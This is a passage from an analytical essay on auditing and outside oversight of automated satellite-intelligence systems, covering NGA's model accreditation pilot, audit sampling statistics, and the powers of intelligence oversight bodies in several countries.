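The US imagery agency NGA has begun to turn part of this testing into a standard procedure. On 3 September 2024, it announced a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (NGA, 2024). GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which includes satellite image analysis. Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". It therefore examines how developers built and tested a model, as well as how the model performs.

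Whitworth, then the agency's director, linked the programme to positive identification, the confirmation that an object is what the analyst thinks it is. He told reporters that a mistake could require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation" (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). He said the pilot would cover generative AI as well as conventional image recognition.

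By May 2025 the agency had accredited only two models, one used in its part of Maven and one developed by another intelligence agency, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). It had also set criteria for a "model card", a standard document that typically describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. A year later it invited companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could help firms win government contracts, which gives them a reason to submit their models for testing.

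This is a useful start, but the launch announcement includes no pass mark and no rule for when a model would need accreditation again. An accredited ship detector can still fail in a harbour unlike those in its tests. A loop made entirely of accredited models can also fail if one model's mistakes determine what data the next one receives.

NGA will soon have to deal with that wider problem. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that will continuously present options to collection managers, based on standing needs, events and the satellites' limits. People would still choose, but only from the options the service presents. Accrediting the whole service would have to include testing which options it leaves out.

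### How much a random sample can find

Tests can't cover every situation, so auditors also have to examine decisions from normal operation. They usually take a random sample because they can't read them all. Suppose they check 300 decisions and find no faults. If the true fault rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no faults, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

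One per cent can still be a lot. If the system made 50,000 decisions, as many as 500 could be faulty. Now suppose 50 of them, or 0.1%, are unlawful. The chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26

So the auditors would find nothing about three times in four, and might then report that all was well. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to sample about 2,900 decisions. At 20 minutes per decision, reviewing 300 takes 100 hours and reviewing 2,900 takes almost 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work.

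These figures hold only if auditors recognise every unlawful decision they read. If they recognise 80%, the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 drops to 21%. Finding one unlawful decision in 300 is consistent with anything from about 4 to 900 among the 50,000, so the auditors should look for related cases instead of treating it as an isolated mistake.

A sample drawn from risky decisions can be much more likely to include an unlawful one. Signs of risk include an image of a domestic area, a link to a named person, a long chain of follow-ups, or an officer who approved within a few seconds. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 decisions have at least one of these signs, and they include 40 of the 50 unlawful decisions. A random sample of 150 from those 2,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unlawful decision.

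The auditors could spend their other 150 reviews on a random sample of everything. Because the risk-based sample uses the rest of their reviews, finding no faults in the random one would show only that the overall fault rate is below 2%, instead of below 1%. They still need the random sample because the risk-based one can't measure the overall rate and will miss problems nobody thought to list. Random selection also makes it harder for staff who know the signs of risk to avoid scrutiny.

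Software can check all 50,000 orders against simple rules, such as the permitted area, the expiry date and whether an officer approved. If 45 of the 50 unlawful decisions broke such a rule, the check would catch all 45, and could do so before the satellite took the image. It would miss an order that followed the rules for a bad purpose. It would also miss the error if somebody had entered the wrong area in the standing order, because every later request would match the mistake. Auditors should therefore read the standing orders, because there are far fewer of them and a single bad one could have produced all 50 unlawful decisions.

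Every method described so far relies on a complete log. The FBI's filter tool ran searches that its staff never counted as queries, so no sample of recorded queries could have included them. Auditors of a satellite loop can detect such gaps more easily, because they can compare the system's record of its orders with the satellite operators' own logs and invoices. If the operators charged for nine images and the system's log contains eight, someone has to account for the difference.

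### Outside oversight

An agency can run these audits itself, but it has reasons to prefer a reassuring result. Outside bodies are more credible if they can get the data, understand it and act on what they find. Five existing bodies or groups of bodies differ widely in their ability to do these things.

| Body | Access | Technical help | Power to stop an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Information and assistance from the agencies it inspects | Inspectors and an expert technology panel | Judges can refuse a warrant or its renewal |
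| Netherlands: CTIVD | Direct access to relevant systems; staff must answer | Can commission outside experts | Yes, for some powers under the temporary law |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Can inspect technical systems independently | No, it makes recommendations |
| US: inspectors general | Their own agencies' records; subpoenas for outside documents | Auditors and investigators | No, they report to the agency head and Congress |
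| US: Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism | A small staff | No, it advises and reports |

IPCO's strongest power is to approve or refuse warrants before an operation. For interception, hacking and other powers that require a warrant, a minister's decision normally takes effect only after a judge at IPCO approves it. Prior approval suits a search with a stable list of targets better than one that keeps finding new targets. An order for a satellite photograph may not need this kind of warrant, in which case the judge would first encounter the loop when it searched somebody's messages.

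The Dutch arrangement comes closest to the oversight a loop needs. The CTIVD can search the services' systems directly, question staff under oath and enter their premises. For one sensitive process, the handling of unknown software vulnerabilities, it draws its own sample from those systems at least every six months. Drawing its own sample matters because the calculations above apply only to random samples. If the agency chose the 300 decisions, finding no faults in them would prove very little.

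The temporary law took effect in July 2024, but the CTIVD began binding supervision of newly added targets only in October 2025. Even then, the CTIVD wasn't ready to supervise automated analysis of data from bulk interception, the part most like a closed loop. It told parliament that it still had little experience with its binding powers and that any future supervisor would need enough money, staff and computing. The government plans to merge the CTIVD with the TIB, the board that approves operations in advance, so that one body can follow an operation from beginning to end.

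The TIB couldn't approve every follow-up in advance. It assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, about 12 a day, and more in 2025. A loop that sought approval for each of the 110 daily alerts in the earlier example would add about 40,000 requests a year. The board would have to approve the rules for follow-ups instead, and a supervisor would have to check how the system applied them.

In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of how the two Dutch services use AI and automated data analysis, with a focus on risks to citizens' rights. It will use the results to decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of that use. A related CTIVD study, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, has already found weaknesses in how the services filter large flows of intercepted data to decide what to keep. They used terms inconsistently and lacked some of the controls needed for the filters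 to work properly. In some cases they were allowed to store only metadata, such as who contacted whom, but it wasn't clear that they kept to this. Inconsistent terms would also weaken a decision record, for example if two teams used "collected" or "approved" to mean different things.

A supervisor's power to stop an operation is less useful if the review comes late. In urgent cases, a Dutch minister can approve an operation orally, but the service must then submit the request to the TIB in writing without delay. In July 2024 the two supervisors complained that the AIVD had failed to do this in most urgent cases over the previous six months. They warned that each extra day makes it harder to destroy everything the operation collected if the TIB rejects the request. The minister replied in September 2025 that urgent cases vary too much for a fixed definition of "without delay". A loop would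 make the problem much worse, because it can use one image to order several others within minutes. To undo an unlawful decision, the agency would need to trace and delete all the material that followed from it.

Canada has also only begun to examine AI. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) began with a letter to ministers in October and was still listed as in progress in December. It will establish how departments define, use and govern AI, and identify gaps for later reviews. In January 2026, NSIRA announced the *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities* (2026), a separate review of how Canada's signals intelligence agency chooses its targets. That review could be more relevant to a loop that selects its own targets. But NSIRA (2026) also has to finish its mandatory reviews on time and prepare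 for new duties on complaints about the border agency, so its work on AI must share staff with these tasks.

The American bodies are less independent than their access suggests. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but didn't reinstate the inspectors. The law also lets the defence secretary block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations to protect national security, though Congress must receive an explanation.

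The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is weaker still. Trump removed three of its members in the same month, leaving it with one member and without the quorum it needs to start new projects. Its remit is also limited to counterterrorism, so a loop that tracked fishing boats or freighters might fall outside that remit.

### Secrecy, cost and speed

Agencies have reasonable objections to these records, tests and audits, and the most serious is the need for secrecy. A spy who obtained a complete set of decision records would learn what an agency was looking for, what it had missed and how to fool its sensors. Adding reviewers also increases the number of people who could leak the records. In 2023, Dutch police arrested two people on suspicion of leaking state secrets they had obtained through their work for the country's counterterrorism coordinator.

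The need for secrecy is a good reason to restrict access to records, but not to go without them. Reviewers can work inside the agency's own systems, as the Dutch oversight committee CTIVD does, and can report secret findings to a parliamentary committee. The agency can also log each time someone opens a record. Secrecy makes outside review more important, because neither the public nor the people under observation can find the mistakes.

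Records can also threaten privacy. To allow replay, an agency might keep photographs and names that the law requires it to delete. It could instead delete the personal data and keep the rest of the record, including the rule, the approval and the hash. Reviewers could not then replay the decision, so they should examine the riskiest cases before the deletion date.

The storage and labor required are a weaker objection. If each of the 400,000 collections that the NRO's new constellation made in 2025 needed an extra gigabyte, they would add 400 terabytes. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA already stored more than 290 petabytes with one cloud company, over 700 times as much. Skilled auditors are harder to find than storage, but auditing a sample of 300 decisions takes about 100 hours, which is modest for a system that makes 50,000 decisions.

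Testing is the main source of delay. Saving a record and checking an order against fixed rules should take well under a second, and a later audit doesn't delay anything, but a 90-day accreditation can hold up a new model. If a supplier releases a better model every two months, the accredited version will always be out of date, and an agency that uses only that version may miss threats that the newer one would have found. Whitworth wanted the process to be "swift and repeatable" for this reason. As a compromise, an agency could let a new version run after the quick comparison of past decisions, but only for repeat images and other low-risk orders until it passes the full tests.
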